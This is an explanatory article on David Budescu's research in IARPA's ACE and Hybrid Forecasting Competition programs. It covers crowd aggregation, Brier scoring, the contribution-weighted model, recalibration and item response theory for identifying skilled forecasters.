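# David Budescu's work in IARPA's geopolitical and hybrid forecasting programs

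## The two IARPA programs and Budescu's place in them

David Budescu, a psychologist and professor emeritus at Fordham University, studies how people judge probabilities and how to combine many people's judgments into one. In the 2010s he worked in two forecasting programs run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies.

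In the first program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), five teams competed to forecast world events with crowds of people. The second, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), added machine forecasts to the crowd's forecasts. Budescu's ACE team lost to the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that made "superforecasters" famous. Budescu published with both psychologists a few years later.

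### Averaging forecasts and scoring them

Both programs rest on the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of an average of many guesses to be more accurate than the typical guess. *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, a draft by Budescu and Eva Chen from her years as his colleague at Fordham, retells the idea's founding anecdote. In 1907 Francis Galton, who hoped to show how badly ordinary people judge, found that a fairground crowd's combined estimate of an ox's weight was about one pound off.

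Averaging forecasts can improve accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of a ceasefire. One forecaster makes too much of a hopeful speech and says 85%, while another dwells on last year's failed talks and says 55%. Their average is 70%. But if both had read the same mistaken news report and said 40%, their average would be 40%, and adding more forecasters who made the same error wouldn't change it.

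Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average of n forecasts then has variance σ²[1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n]. Averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the variance to 0.01σ² if ρ = 0, but only to about 0.31σ² if ρ = 0.3, which is barely better than averaging three independent forecasts.

People can make the same errors because they share sources or because they talk to each other. In an experiment that Budescu and Chen describe, Jan Lorenz and colleagues let 144 people revise their answers to factual questions after seeing what others had answered. The answers became more alike but no more accurate. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, the published version of the draft, Budescu and Chen (2014) therefore want a crowd whose members know something, have a reason to say what they believe, answer independently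 and draw on different information. Real crowds rarely meet these conditions, so they weight forecasters by what each adds to the crowd.

ACE and HFC both measured accuracy with the Brier score, which was originally used to check weather forecasts. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the truth (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives a yes-or-no event a probability of 0.5 scores (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.5 whether or not it happens. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

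The rule also rewards honest reporting. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q has an expected score of 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is smallest when q = p.

Budescu and Chen reverse the scale so that higher is better. Their quadratic score is 100 minus 50 times the Brier score, so the 90% forecast scores 99 if the event happens and 19 if it doesn't. The 0.5 forecast always scores 75 on yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster can get that score without knowing anything about them.

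### ACE and the team that lost

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes a program to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, more precise and quicker. IARPA wanted better ways to get probabilities from people, including conditional ones ("if X happens, how likely is Y?"), combine them mathematically and present the results to users. It hired five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The GJP was the Berkeley entry, though Tetlock and Mellers soon ran it from the University of Pennsylvania.

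Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods, but all five answered the same questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. There were about 100 questions a year, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The teams submitted forecasts every day, and an independent evaluator scored them against the outcomes and compared them with the unweighted mean of a benchmark group's forecasts. After the second year, the GJP was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the other four teams.

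Sources give different start dates, partly because some date the program and others the tournament. The case study puts the program's launch in 2010. Mellers and colleagues write that the tournament started in September 2011, and Wolfram (2020), in *Prediction Market Analysis for Accuracy*, writes that it ran until June 2015.

The website of Budescu's team is harder to date. Budescu and Chen say it opened in July 2010, but their question counts suggest a later date. They report 15 to 20 new questions a month and analyze 104 yes-or-no questions up to January 2012, which is five to seven months' worth. If July 2010 is right, about two thirds of the questions must have been of some other kind. Fordham University, in a news item on the project, says the study began "last May". The item's sample question is whether the Dow Jones will reach 13,500 by the end of July, which suggests that the item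 dates from 2012. Most likely, work began in May 2011 and the site opened that July.

That site belonged to the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), the entry led by Applied Research Associates. Fordham was one of its partners, along with the universities of Maryland, Michigan and Missouri, the University of California at Irvine, Wake Forest, Ohio State and the research firm Global Cognition. Wake Forest University names Dirk Warnaar as principal investigator and describes a process in which volunteers could anonymously share what they knew before they forecast. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and set probabilities with a slider. A leaderboard was the only explicit reward, and nine in ten volunteers never revised a forecast.

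Budescu's group at Fordham worked on two of IARPA's problems. The first was how to show a crowd's forecasts to someone who has to make a decision. If 200 volunteers estimate the chance of a major change in Cuba's government within a year, the average doesn't show whether they agree. The group showed people the same forecasts in different graphical displays and tested whether they could read off the statistics, summarize them and tell consensus from disagreement. The second problem was how to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the likelihood of some event in Afghanistan if the United States withdraws most of its forces by a given date. These forecasts require thinking about two unknown events at once.

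### How the GJP won

The GJP was harder to join, requiring a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. It paid forecasters $150 for the first year if they answered enough questions. In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to one of two 45-minute training courses or to none. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but with access to the crowd's forecasts, in teams of up to 25, or in a prediction market. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The better course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average any available polls and models, and watch for overconfidence.

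For the second year, the GJP put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. The term refers to their rank among the GJP's own forecasters, not to a fixed level of accuracy. The elite teams were much more accurate than untrained forecasters working alone. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the teams' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for the untrained forecasters.

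If luck had put the 60 at the top, they should have fallen back toward the average in their second year, and Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. But their design can't separate talent from treatment, because the GJP picked these people for their records, told them they were exceptional and gave them strong teammates, all at the same time. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) concede this in *Forecasting Tournaments* when they ask how the superforecasters would have done without the label.

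Nobody disputes that the GJP won, but estimates of its lead differ. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best algorithms beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The government case study puts the algorithms' lead over the benchmark at about 70%. These percentages use different baselines, so they need not match.

Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment and retention with roughly 10% of their forecasters' advantage over those in other programs. Training contributed about 10%, as did working in teams or markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35% over unweighted averaging. Much of that came from extremizing, or pushing a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. For example, an average of 70% might become 90% if the people with good records leaned that way. By the GJP's own account, then, its largest single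 gain came from aggregation, which is Budescu's field, although the project is famous for its people.

### From rivals to co-authors

Tetlock and colleagues gave credit to the teams they had beaten, writing that the winner of such a tournament need not be the biggest contributor to science. Budescu co-wrote two of the three examples they gave from other programs. One was a method he developed with Chen for distinguishing forecasters who contribute to a crowd's forecast from those who don't. The other, with Brandon Turner, Mark Steyvers, Edgar Merkle and Thomas Wallsten, showed that combining judgments works best after a correction for over- or underconfidence.

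Chen co-wrote that article with three others. She had moved from Fordham to Pennsylvania and seems to have connected the two teams. *Contribution weighted model*, a set of her slides with the GJP's web address on the last page, presents the method she had developed with Budescu and reports that it works best where training or teamwork has given the crowd some expertise. Training and teamwork were the GJP's experimental conditions. In 2016 she and Budescu published a paper with Mellers and Tetlock among the co-authors. In 2017 Budescu worked with Mellers and Tetlock again, applying item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, to forecasts from the GJP, the team that had beaten him.

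### HFC and random assignment

The ACE tournament had tested crowds of human forecasters. In *HFC Proposers' Day* (2016), program manager Seth Goldstein set out IARPA's plan for a successor in which people and statistical models would forecast together. He ruled out entries that used only human judgment or only machines. He planned 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times ACE's number, so that teams would have to ration human attention and leave the routine work to models. The target was to beat ACE's Brier score of about 0.15, which corresponds to giving a probability of roughly 72% to yes-or-no events that happen. The program was planned to last four years but ended in May 2020 after nearly three, according to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*.

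Three research groups competed, although IARPA lists only two prime contractors, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The institute led Budescu's team, Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events (SAGE). *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) describes another HFC system, MATRICS, which also gave forecasters machine guidance and then combined human and machine forecasts.

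The most important difference between HFC and ACE was how teams got their forecasters. An ACE team could improve its results by attracting better forecasters, as the GJP did. In HFC, the organizers recruited forecasters centrally and assigned them to teams at random at the start of each season, so differences in the teams' performance are much better evidence about their methods. This also meant that each team had only the six to eight months of a season to identify its good forecasters.

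The first season used unpaid volunteers. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the GJP, hosted a warm-up round and announced that forecasting would start on 7 March 2018, with a second intake in mid-April because so many people had signed up. Of the 1,939 people who were placed in SAGE and took its entry tests, only 559 went on to forecast. For the second season, the organizers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts.

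SAGE included people from both sides of the old rivalry. Budescu and Mark Himmelstein represented Fordham, and the team also included Steyvers, Budescu's co-author from the ACE years, and Pavel Atanasov, who had worked on the GJP's training and teamwork experiments. *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the system, and Budescu was a co-author. The main report, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), has 29 authors, so its results should be credited to the team rather than to him in particular. His own interest shows more clearly in a smaller 2021 paper with Himmelstein and Atanasov on predicting which forecasters will be accurate, listed on Fordham University's *David Budescu* page.

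### The data

The two programs left four bodies of data that matter for Budescu's work.

| Data | Questions | Forecasters | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACES, to April 2012 | 104, then 90 more | 1,233 on the first 104 | Supplement to Budescu and Chen's article |
| GJP, 2011–2015 | About 500 | 2,246 at the start of year one | Harvard Dataverse |
| HFC season one, March–November 2018 | 188 | 559 active in SAGE | Question list, in a journal supplement |
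| HFC season two, April–November 2019 | 398 | 547 in SAGE (73,293 forecasts); 538 in the control group (79,611 forecasts) | Harvard Dataverse, on two pages |

IARPA (2017) announced the release of the GJP's data, which contain millions of forecasts. For HFC's second season, Benjamin and colleagues cite one Dataverse page for SAGE's forecasts and model output and another for the control group's forecasts and the questions' outcomes. Rerunning the comparison between SAGE and the control group requires both. The control group came from the same pool of recruits but worked on a separate platform, without machine forecasts or historical charts.

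The ACES data have many gaps. The average volunteer answered about ten of the first 104 questions, and 420 of the 1,233 answered ten or more. The first batch had 127 forecasters per question, and the second had 39. That fits the government case study, which reports that four of the five ACE teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people.

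## Weighting forecasters by what they add to the crowd

A plain average gives a careless volunteer as much influence as a careful one. Giving the better forecaster more weight can reduce the error, but misjudging who is better can increase it. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better one and 2 for the worse. Their plain average has an error variance of 0.75. The best possible weights, two thirds and one third, reduce it to 0.67. Giving the larger weight to the worse forecaster instead raises it to 1.00, an increase three times as large as the reduction from the best weights.

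The plain average also has a strong record. Turner and Steyvers, in *A Wisdom of the Crowd Approach to Forecasting*, cite the view that no method can beat it by more than 20%. Budescu and Chen review evidence for and against unequal weights. Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows, and in two comparisons it generally beat both the plain average and the best single expert. Soll and Larrick object that such weights rely heavily on a few people, which is risky when the test questions differ from the real ones. According to *Getting more wisdom from the crowd*, unequal weights suit judges with known and stable accuracy, and knowing how the judges' errors depend on one another helps further.

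Budescu and Chen do without test questions. They measure each forecaster against the crowd, on the questions the crowd is answering anyway.

### The contribution score

The method has four steps:

1. For each resolved question i, take the crowd's mean forecast and compute its quadratic score, Sᵢ.
2. Remove forecaster j, recompute the mean and score it again. Call the result Sᵢ⁻ʲ.
3. Average the difference over the Nⱼ questions that j answered: Cⱼ = Σᵢ(Sᵢ − Sᵢ⁻ʲ)/Nⱼ. This is j's contribution score.
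4. Drop everyone whose score is zero or negative. Weight the others in proportion to their scores, so that wⱼ = Cⱼ/ΣC, and use the weighted average to forecast new questions.

The result is the contribution-weighted model (CWM). For example, suppose three forecasters predict two events that both happen. The whole crowd's mean forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 score 84 and 99.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Crowd's scores without them | Contribution score | Own mean score |
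|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 69.75, 99.75 | 6.75 | 97.5 |
| B | 0.4, 0.9 | 91, 99 | −3.5 | 81.5 |
| C | 0.5, 1.0 | 87.75, 97.75 | −1.25 | 87.5 |

Only A helped the crowd on balance, so A gets all the weight. Weights proportional to the forecasters' own scores would be nearly equal, between 31% and 37%. If A, B and C give a third event probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, the CWM forecast is 0.7, while the own-score weights give 0.51, close to the plain average of 0.5. Two events are far too few to justify ignoring B and C.

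C's forecast for the second event was perfect but added only 1.25 points, because the crowd was nearly right already. A little algebra shows why. On a yes-or-no question with n forecasters, let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says p when the crowd's mean is m then contributes

100[2(o − m)(p − m)/(n − 1) + (p − m)²/(n − 1)²].

In a large crowd the second term is negligible, leaving the crowd's error multiplied by the forecaster's departure from the crowd. This product is positive when the departure is in the right direction and zero when the forecaster copies the crowd.

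The formula divides by n − 1, so the same departure from the crowd counts about three times as much on a question with 40 forecasters as on one with 120. Budescu and Chen don't adjust for this. A forecaster who exaggerates the crowd's view also gains whenever the crowd favors the correct outcome, so if the crowd is usually too timid, a high contribution score can reflect boldness as well as knowledge. In a master's thesis on the model, Heisig likewise concludes that it only partly identifies individual expertise.

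### The tests on ACES and European forecasts

Budescu and Chen first tried the model on 104 ACES questions, using the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten. About 220 of them had positive contribution scores.

| Method | Mean score | Median score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 88.26 | 91.90 | 39.93 |
| Positive contributors, equally weighted | 86.46 | 89.55 | 39.52 |
| Unweighted mean of all 420 | 83.73 | 87.45 | 41.58 |
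| Past-score weights, top 220 | 80.07 | 89.16 | 9.46 |
| Past-score weights, all 420 | 77.35 | 82.84 | 25.31 |

The CWM closed about 28% of the gap between the unweighted mean and a perfect score. Weighting the positive contributors equally closed 17%, so about 60% of the gain came from choosing whom to include and 40% from the weights. But the CWM's gain shrank to 7% when Budescu and Chen switched to a logarithmic score.

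To check that the model was finding real differences between people, they replaced the volunteers' forecasts with random ones that had the same mean and variance on each question. This preserved the crowd's collective information, but no individual was consistently better than the others. The model did worse with these forecasts than with the real ones.

The main weakness of this test is that a forecast's weights could depend on outcomes that weren't yet known when the forecast was made. For each event, Budescu and Chen calculated the weights from the other 103. This kept an event's own outcome out of its forecast, but an event from the autumn could still help set the weights for a forecast made in the summer.

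A second test on 90 new events, posted between January and April 2012, avoids the problem. Budescu and Chen started with weights from the original 104 events and updated them each time a new event resolved, so the weights for every forecast came only from events that had already resolved. The CWM scored 87.90 against 83.56 for the unweighted mean and did better on 71 of the 90 events. They report this as a 39% improvement, but their stated formula gives about 26% when applied to these two average scores. Their percentages are also more favorable than the formula's in each of the five subject areas, so they may have calculated the improvement for each event and then averaged the results.

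The gain varied by subject. The model added about seven points on military and political questions and almost nothing on business questions. On the 16 economic questions it lost five points, scoring 78.59 against 83.73. Only about ten positive contributors answered the typical economic question, so the weights may have been noisy.

Budescu and Chen then tested the CWM on professionals, using 13 years of quarterly forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of economists and updating the weights once a year. For inflation, the CWM raised the mean score from 57.86 to 60.97. For economic growth, which the economists knew little about, its mean score was only 54.48, worse than the 57.15 that anyone could get by giving all seven possible ranges the same probability.

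The inflation forecasts also show how contribution differs from accuracy. Of the 76 economists with at least ten forecasts, 15 scored worse than that know-nothing baseline but still had positive average contributions. They did well in some periods and badly in others, and the model gave them weight in 63% of the quarters. A plain average of the top six contributors' forecasts scored 62.57, better than the full CWM. But Budescu and Chen chose six after trying every crowd size on the same data, so a crowd of six chosen in advance might not do as well.

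### Does it work best with trained forecasters?

In *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model*, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) tested the model on two years of GJP data and concluded that training and teamwork make it work better. Slides by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, reach the same conclusion. The scores below come from those slides and cover forecasters who answered at least 20 questions. The last column is computed from the scores because the slides' figure for trained teams in the first period, 50.82%, doesn't match them and looks like a misprint.

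| Period and group | Unweighted mean | Past-score weights | CWM | CWM's gain over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, untrained individuals | 87.98 | 90.69 | 94.08 | 51% |
| 2012–13, trained individuals | 90.61 | 92.84 | 96.64 | 64% |
| 2012–13, untrained teams | 90.77 | 93.40 | 95.20 | 48% |
| 2012–13, trained teams | 93.12 | 95.20 | 97.23 | 60% |
| 2013–14, untrained individuals | 89.82 | 91.83 | 93.67 | 38% |
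| 2013–14, trained individuals | 90.67 | 92.38 | 93.33 | 29% |
| 2013–14, teams without a coach | 95.30 | 95.67 | 95.77 | 10% |
| 2013–14, teams with a coach | 95.13 | 95.09 | 95.67 | 11% |

The CWM beat the unweighted mean in all eight groups, which is good evidence that it works outside ACES. The evidence for the claim about expertise is much weaker. The trained teams of the first period had the highest CWM score, but they also had that period's highest score for the unweighted mean, because better forecasters improve any kind of average.

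The table mostly contradicts the idea that weighting adds more when the crowd is more expert. Weighting produced larger gains for trained forecasters than for untrained ones in the first period, but smaller gains in the second. Teams gained less than individuals with the same training in the first period, and far less than any group of individuals in the second. The teams' smaller gains make sense given how the score works. Teammates share information and their forecasts converge, so the weights have fewer useful departures from the crowd to pick up.

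Past-score weights scored well below the plain average in ACES, yet in this table they beat it in seven of eight groups. Neither the ACES article nor the slides give a formula for them. The ACES weights can't have been simply proportional to the scores, because such weights are nearly equal, as with A, B and C, and would have produced a result close to the plain average's 83.73 instead of 77.35. Budescu and Chen must have used a steeper formula, which would put a lot of weight on a few people.

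That would fit the ACES results. The version with the top 220 volunteers had a better median score than the plain average but a very bad worst score, as happens when a few heavily weighted people are confidently wrong. Longer records may have made this approach safer in the GJP data. The ACES result is weak evidence against weighting by past scores in general, since a formula with less extreme weights might have done better.

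### Correcting the probabilities themselves

Another way to improve a crowd's forecast is recalibration, which leaves the choice of people alone and corrects the probabilities they give. Budescu took this approach in his paper with Turner and three others. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe the correction the five used. It turns a probability p into a new one, p̂, by way of the log odds:

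log[p̂/(1 − p̂)] = γ log[p/(1 − p)] + τ.

If γ is above 1, the correction pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%. If τ is below zero, the correction lowers all of them. For example, with γ = 2 and τ = 0, a 70% forecast becomes 84%.

Turner and his co-authors applied it to 176 yes-or-no ACES questions. They estimated γ and τ on 90% of the questions, forecast the remaining 10%, and repeated this until they had forecast every question. Correcting the crowd's average improved its Brier score by 22%. Correcting each forecast first and then averaging the log odds raised the improvement to 27%. Averaging log odds gives confident forecasts more influence. For example, the average of 50% and 90% is 70%, but averaging their log odds gives 75%.

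Giving each volunteer a personal correction raised the improvement only to 28% and did worse than the shared correction on 74% of the questions. In an earlier trial on ACES data, Turner and Steyvers had found that modeling individual distortions raised the improvement from 4.7% to 9.6%, but only 18 questions had resolved by then.

The fitted correction mostly lowered forecasts, turning 50% into about 33% and 80% into about 71%. All 176 questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and usually it didn't, so the model corrected for the volunteers' tendency to overestimate change. This is useful for questions of that kind, but it could make forecasts worse on questions where "yes" means nothing changes.

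The correction can also produce incoherent results. If a volunteer gives 50% to both "it will happen" and "it won't happen", and the same correction applies to both, the corrected probabilities add up to only 66%. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether calibration curves can correct probabilities at all.

Han and Budescu extended recalibration to forecasts spread over many ranges, such as inflation between 1.5% and 2%. With C ranges, their function pushes probabilities away from 1/C when γ is above 1 and toward it when γ is below 1. They tested it on the European economists, estimating γ from earlier forecasts whose outcomes were already known. It cut the average Brier score for the current year by about a third for each of inflation, growth and unemployment, but made all three scores worse for the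 year after next. A correction for long-range forecasts has to be estimated from forecasts made years earlier, and the economy may have changed since then.

### Weighting against extremizing

On ACES data, recalibration improved on the plain average by 27% and the CWM by 28%. The two studies used different selections of questions and neither compared the methods directly, so it's unclear whether they fix different problems or largely the same one. The boldness problem suggests some overlap. If the crowd's average is not extreme enough, the CWM will give more weight to people with more extreme forecasts, which moves the average in roughly the same way as extremizing.

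There also seems to be no comparison with the GJP's winning extremizing algorithms. *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* cites the project's papers on extremizing, but the slides compare the CWM only with the unweighted mean and weights based on past scores. Beating those two doesn't show that the CWM would have improved the winning entry.

There is also a theoretical reason to think weights alone aren't enough. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that any non-trivial weighted average of different forecasts is suboptimal and needs extremizing. For example, suppose two people start from even odds, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say about 84%, but any weighted average of the two forecasts, including the CWM's, would be 70%. The obvious next step would be to extremize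 the CWM's forecast, perhaps gently, since Han and Budescu note that expert groups need less extremizing than others.

In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) used 303 yes-or-no questions from all four years of the GJP. He weighted forecasters by past accuracy and by how often they updated, kept the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, and extremized the result. The least accurate forecaster got a tenth of the accuracy weight of the most accurate. The study does not establish how much either the weighting or the extremizing adds.

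This combined forecast beat every statistical model Martin tried. He measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. The combined forecast reached 0.985, against 0.940 for the best Bayesian network. But Martin didn't include an unweighted mean, so his results can't show what the weights added. They also can't show what extremizing added, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, which extremizing doesn't change.

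### How long a record the weights need

All these weights require a track record. Budescu and Chen required ten answers, which excluded two thirds of the ACES volunteers, and Chen and colleagues required 20. Both thresholds are low. Budescu and Chen calculated that an event with a 60% chance of happening on each of ten occasions has a 37% chance of happening five times or fewer. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time can therefore easily look no better than chance after ten questions. The chance of being right on half or fewer is still 24% with 20 questions and 10% with 50.

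Probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, so the weights may become useful sooner than this suggests. In their earlier draft, Budescu and Chen tested the model on 93 people's forecasts for the 2007 American football season, with simulated experts as a benchmark, and reported that it identified the simulated experts quite quickly. Real experts are probably harder to identify, because the simulated ones were built to be consistently good.

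Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test on trained individuals from the GJP's 2013–14 data. They used 25 practice questions to set the weights, kept the top 20 contributors, and used those contributors' forecasts on 36 other questions. The score was 95.29, and they estimate that this would cost 57% less than using everyone. With 40 practice questions and 15 contributors left after random dropout, the score was 93.97.

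Old successes in a long record may also stop being relevant. Budescu and Chen simulated 90 forecasters, 30 of whom could see only one of two clues to what would happen. When that clue became the only one that mattered, those 30 rose from a third of the positive contributors to just 40%. Budescu and Chen suggest calculating scores from recent questions only, which would adapt faster but leave even less data on each forecaster.

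For newcomers, they propose blending a forecaster's contribution score with a constant K, such as an equal share for everyone:

Cₜ = WₜCₜ₋₁ + (1 − Wₜ)K.

The weight on the record, Wₜ, starts at 0, so the model begins as the plain average. Wₜ rises toward 1 as questions resolve. Budescu and Chen didn't test this version or say how fast Wₜ should rise.

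## Identifying skilled forecasters early

Forecasters have no contribution scores until some questions have resolved. Budescu worked on this cold-start problem at Fordham with Mark Himmelstein, first using HFC data and then running their own experiment.

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) distinguish between accuracy, performance and skill. Accuracy is how close a single forecast came to the outcome. Performance is a person's record in a particular competition, including how actively they took part. Skill is the stable trait that makes some people's forecasts reliably better than others'. Researchers can't observe skill directly, so they estimate it from performance, which also depends on luck, which questions people chose and when they answered.

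### How well skill persists

Forecasters' performance in the GJP was moderately consistent from year to year, as one would expect if skill is a stable trait. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that forecasters' ranks on the Brier-score leaderboard correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. Ranks based on earnings in the GJP's prediction markets correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18.

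Skill looks more stable when accuracy isn't compared across time periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein took 515 GJP forecasters who worked alone and split each person's questions into two random halves. Accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other.

With a correlation of 0.44 between seasons, someone two standard deviations above average in one season would be expected to finish only about 0.9 above average in the next. The superforecasters didn't fall back in their second year, probably in part because they had joined elite teams.

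Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, find a much higher correlation between forecasters' scores in different GJP seasons, averaging 0.70. But they multiply each person's accuracy score by the share of questions that person answered. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because some people consistently answered more questions than others, and the 0.70 isn't comparable with 0.37 and 0.44.

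HFC teams had much less time than the GJP to identify skilled forecasters. The GJP could judge forecasters over a season of about nine months and use the best of them the following year, but HFC's organizers assigned forecasters afresh for each season, which lasted six to eight months. Questions stayed open for an average of 68 days in the first season and 87 in the second, so a team that waited for long track records would have had little time left to use them.

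### Comparing people who answered different questions

Ranking forecasters by their average Brier scores, where lower is better, can put them in the wrong order when some answer harder questions than others. Suppose the typical forecaster scores 0.10 on easy questions and 0.60 on hard ones. Ann answers nine easy questions, scoring 0.12 on each, and one hard question, scoring 0.65. Ben answers one easy question, scoring 0.08, and nine hard ones, scoring 0.50 on each. Ann's average of 0.17 looks far better than Ben's 0.46, although she did worse than the typical forecaster on every question and he did better on every question.

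Timing also makes forecasters' scores hard to compare. Forecasting gets easier as a deadline approaches, so someone who answers only in the last week has an advantage over someone who answers when the question opens. The Brier score squares errors, so a few large ones can dominate a person's average.

Item response theory (IRT) deals with differences between questions by estimating people's skill and the questions' properties together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a person answers a test question correctly is

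P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates people whose skill is near b. If two people with θ = 1 and θ = −1 answer a question with b = 0 and a = 2, their chances of being correct are 88% and 12%. If a is 0.5 instead, the chances are 62% and 38%, so their answers are much weaker evidence of which person is better.

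Bo, Budescu, Lewis, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) used data from the Good Judgment Project (GJP) to adapt item response theory (IRT), which usually models right or wrong answers, to probability forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that gave probability p to what happened has a Brier score of 2(1 − p)². A higher p always means a lower, and therefore better, score, so a model of p is also a model of the Brier score.

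Bo and her co-authors sorted the forecasts into ordered bins because so many were at 0%, 50% or 100%. The usual model for ordered bins gives each question a series of thresholds instead of a single difficulty, and more skilled people are more likely to pass each one. The resulting skill estimate works roughly like a weighted average of a person's accuracy, with weights that depend on the questions.

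Their model didn't account for timing. An earlier model by Edgar Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016), did, but it didn't explicitly tie skill to a scoring rule. Both teams used data only from popular GJP questions and especially active forecasters, which avoided the gaps in most tournament data.

Himmelstein and colleagues combined the two approaches and applied them to every HFC question. They first turned each Brier score into an accuracy between 0 and 1:

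accuracy = 1 − √(Brier/2).

On a yes-or-no question this is simply p, but the formula also works for questions with up to five possible answers. They then stretched the scale with a probit transformation, which turns an accuracy of 0.5 into 0 and makes the scores closer to a bell curve. Their model for forecaster i on question j, with time t left before the question resolves, is

normalized accuracy = b₀ⱼ + (b₁ⱼ − b₀ⱼ)e^(−b₂t) + λⱼθᵢ + error.

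Expected accuracy is b₀ⱼ when the question is far from resolving and rises to b₁ⱼ when it resolves. The last term before the error is the forecaster's skill, θᵢ, multiplied by λⱼ, which measures how much skill matters on that question.

They compared the IRT model with two measures that take less computing time. The simpler one standardizes people's average accuracy within each question, which adjusts for difficulty but not for timing. The other, a time-adjusted average, adjusts for both but assumes skill matters equally on every question. It runs in seconds, while the IRT model can take an hour or more.

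### Tests against track records

Before HFC's first season, the volunteers assigned to SAGE took a set of tests that lasted 51 minutes on average. Four measured intelligence, mostly through numerical problems and pattern completion. Two questionnaires covered thinking style, including willingness to argue against one's own beliefs. The volunteers also took a true-or-false quiz on political knowledge and reported how confident they were in each answer.

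Himmelstein and colleagues analyzed the 326 people who later made at least five forecasts. Skill estimates from the first and second halves of the season's questions correlated at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure. The test results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variance between forecasters. The researchers divided this explained variance among the predictors using dominance analysis, a method Budescu introduced in 1993 that compares each predictor's contribution across all possible combinations of the others. Education accounted for 44% of the explained variance, intelligence for 21% and thinking style for 19%.

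They then added past performance to the model, updating it after every ten resolved questions, to predict forecasters' accuracy on the season's last 108 questions. After 80 questions resolved, the full model explained 57% of the variance between forecasters when they measured past accuracy with IRT, 41% with the time-adjusted average and 34% with the simple average.

These percentages describe differences in people's average accuracy after the model has allowed for question and timing, not how well anyone can predict the accuracy of a single forecast, which depends heavily on luck. The 57% comes from 216 people who were active early in the season, so subtracting 14% from it doesn't isolate the effect of past performance. The track records came from earlier questions, but the researchers fitted the model to the same later questions they used to measure its success.

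Results were more modest in a stricter test, in which Himmelstein and colleagues measured past performance on the first 60 questions, fitted their models on the next 64 and predicted people's accuracy on the last 64. Predictions from IRT scores alone correlated at 0.41 with measured accuracy, explaining about 17% of the variance. Predictions from the time-adjusted average correlated at 0.36, which was not significantly different, and those from the test results alone correlated at 0.22. Sixty-four questions give only a noisy measure of skill, which limits how high these correlations can be.

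Past performance became a better predictor than the tests after only 20 questions had resolved. This doesn't mean 20 questions were enough to show who was accurate, because "performance" included activity, and the number of forecasts a person had made was the best single predictor until about 40 questions had resolved. Many of these forecasts were updates to earlier answers. A team can count updates before any question resolves, so counting them also partly solves the cold-start problem.

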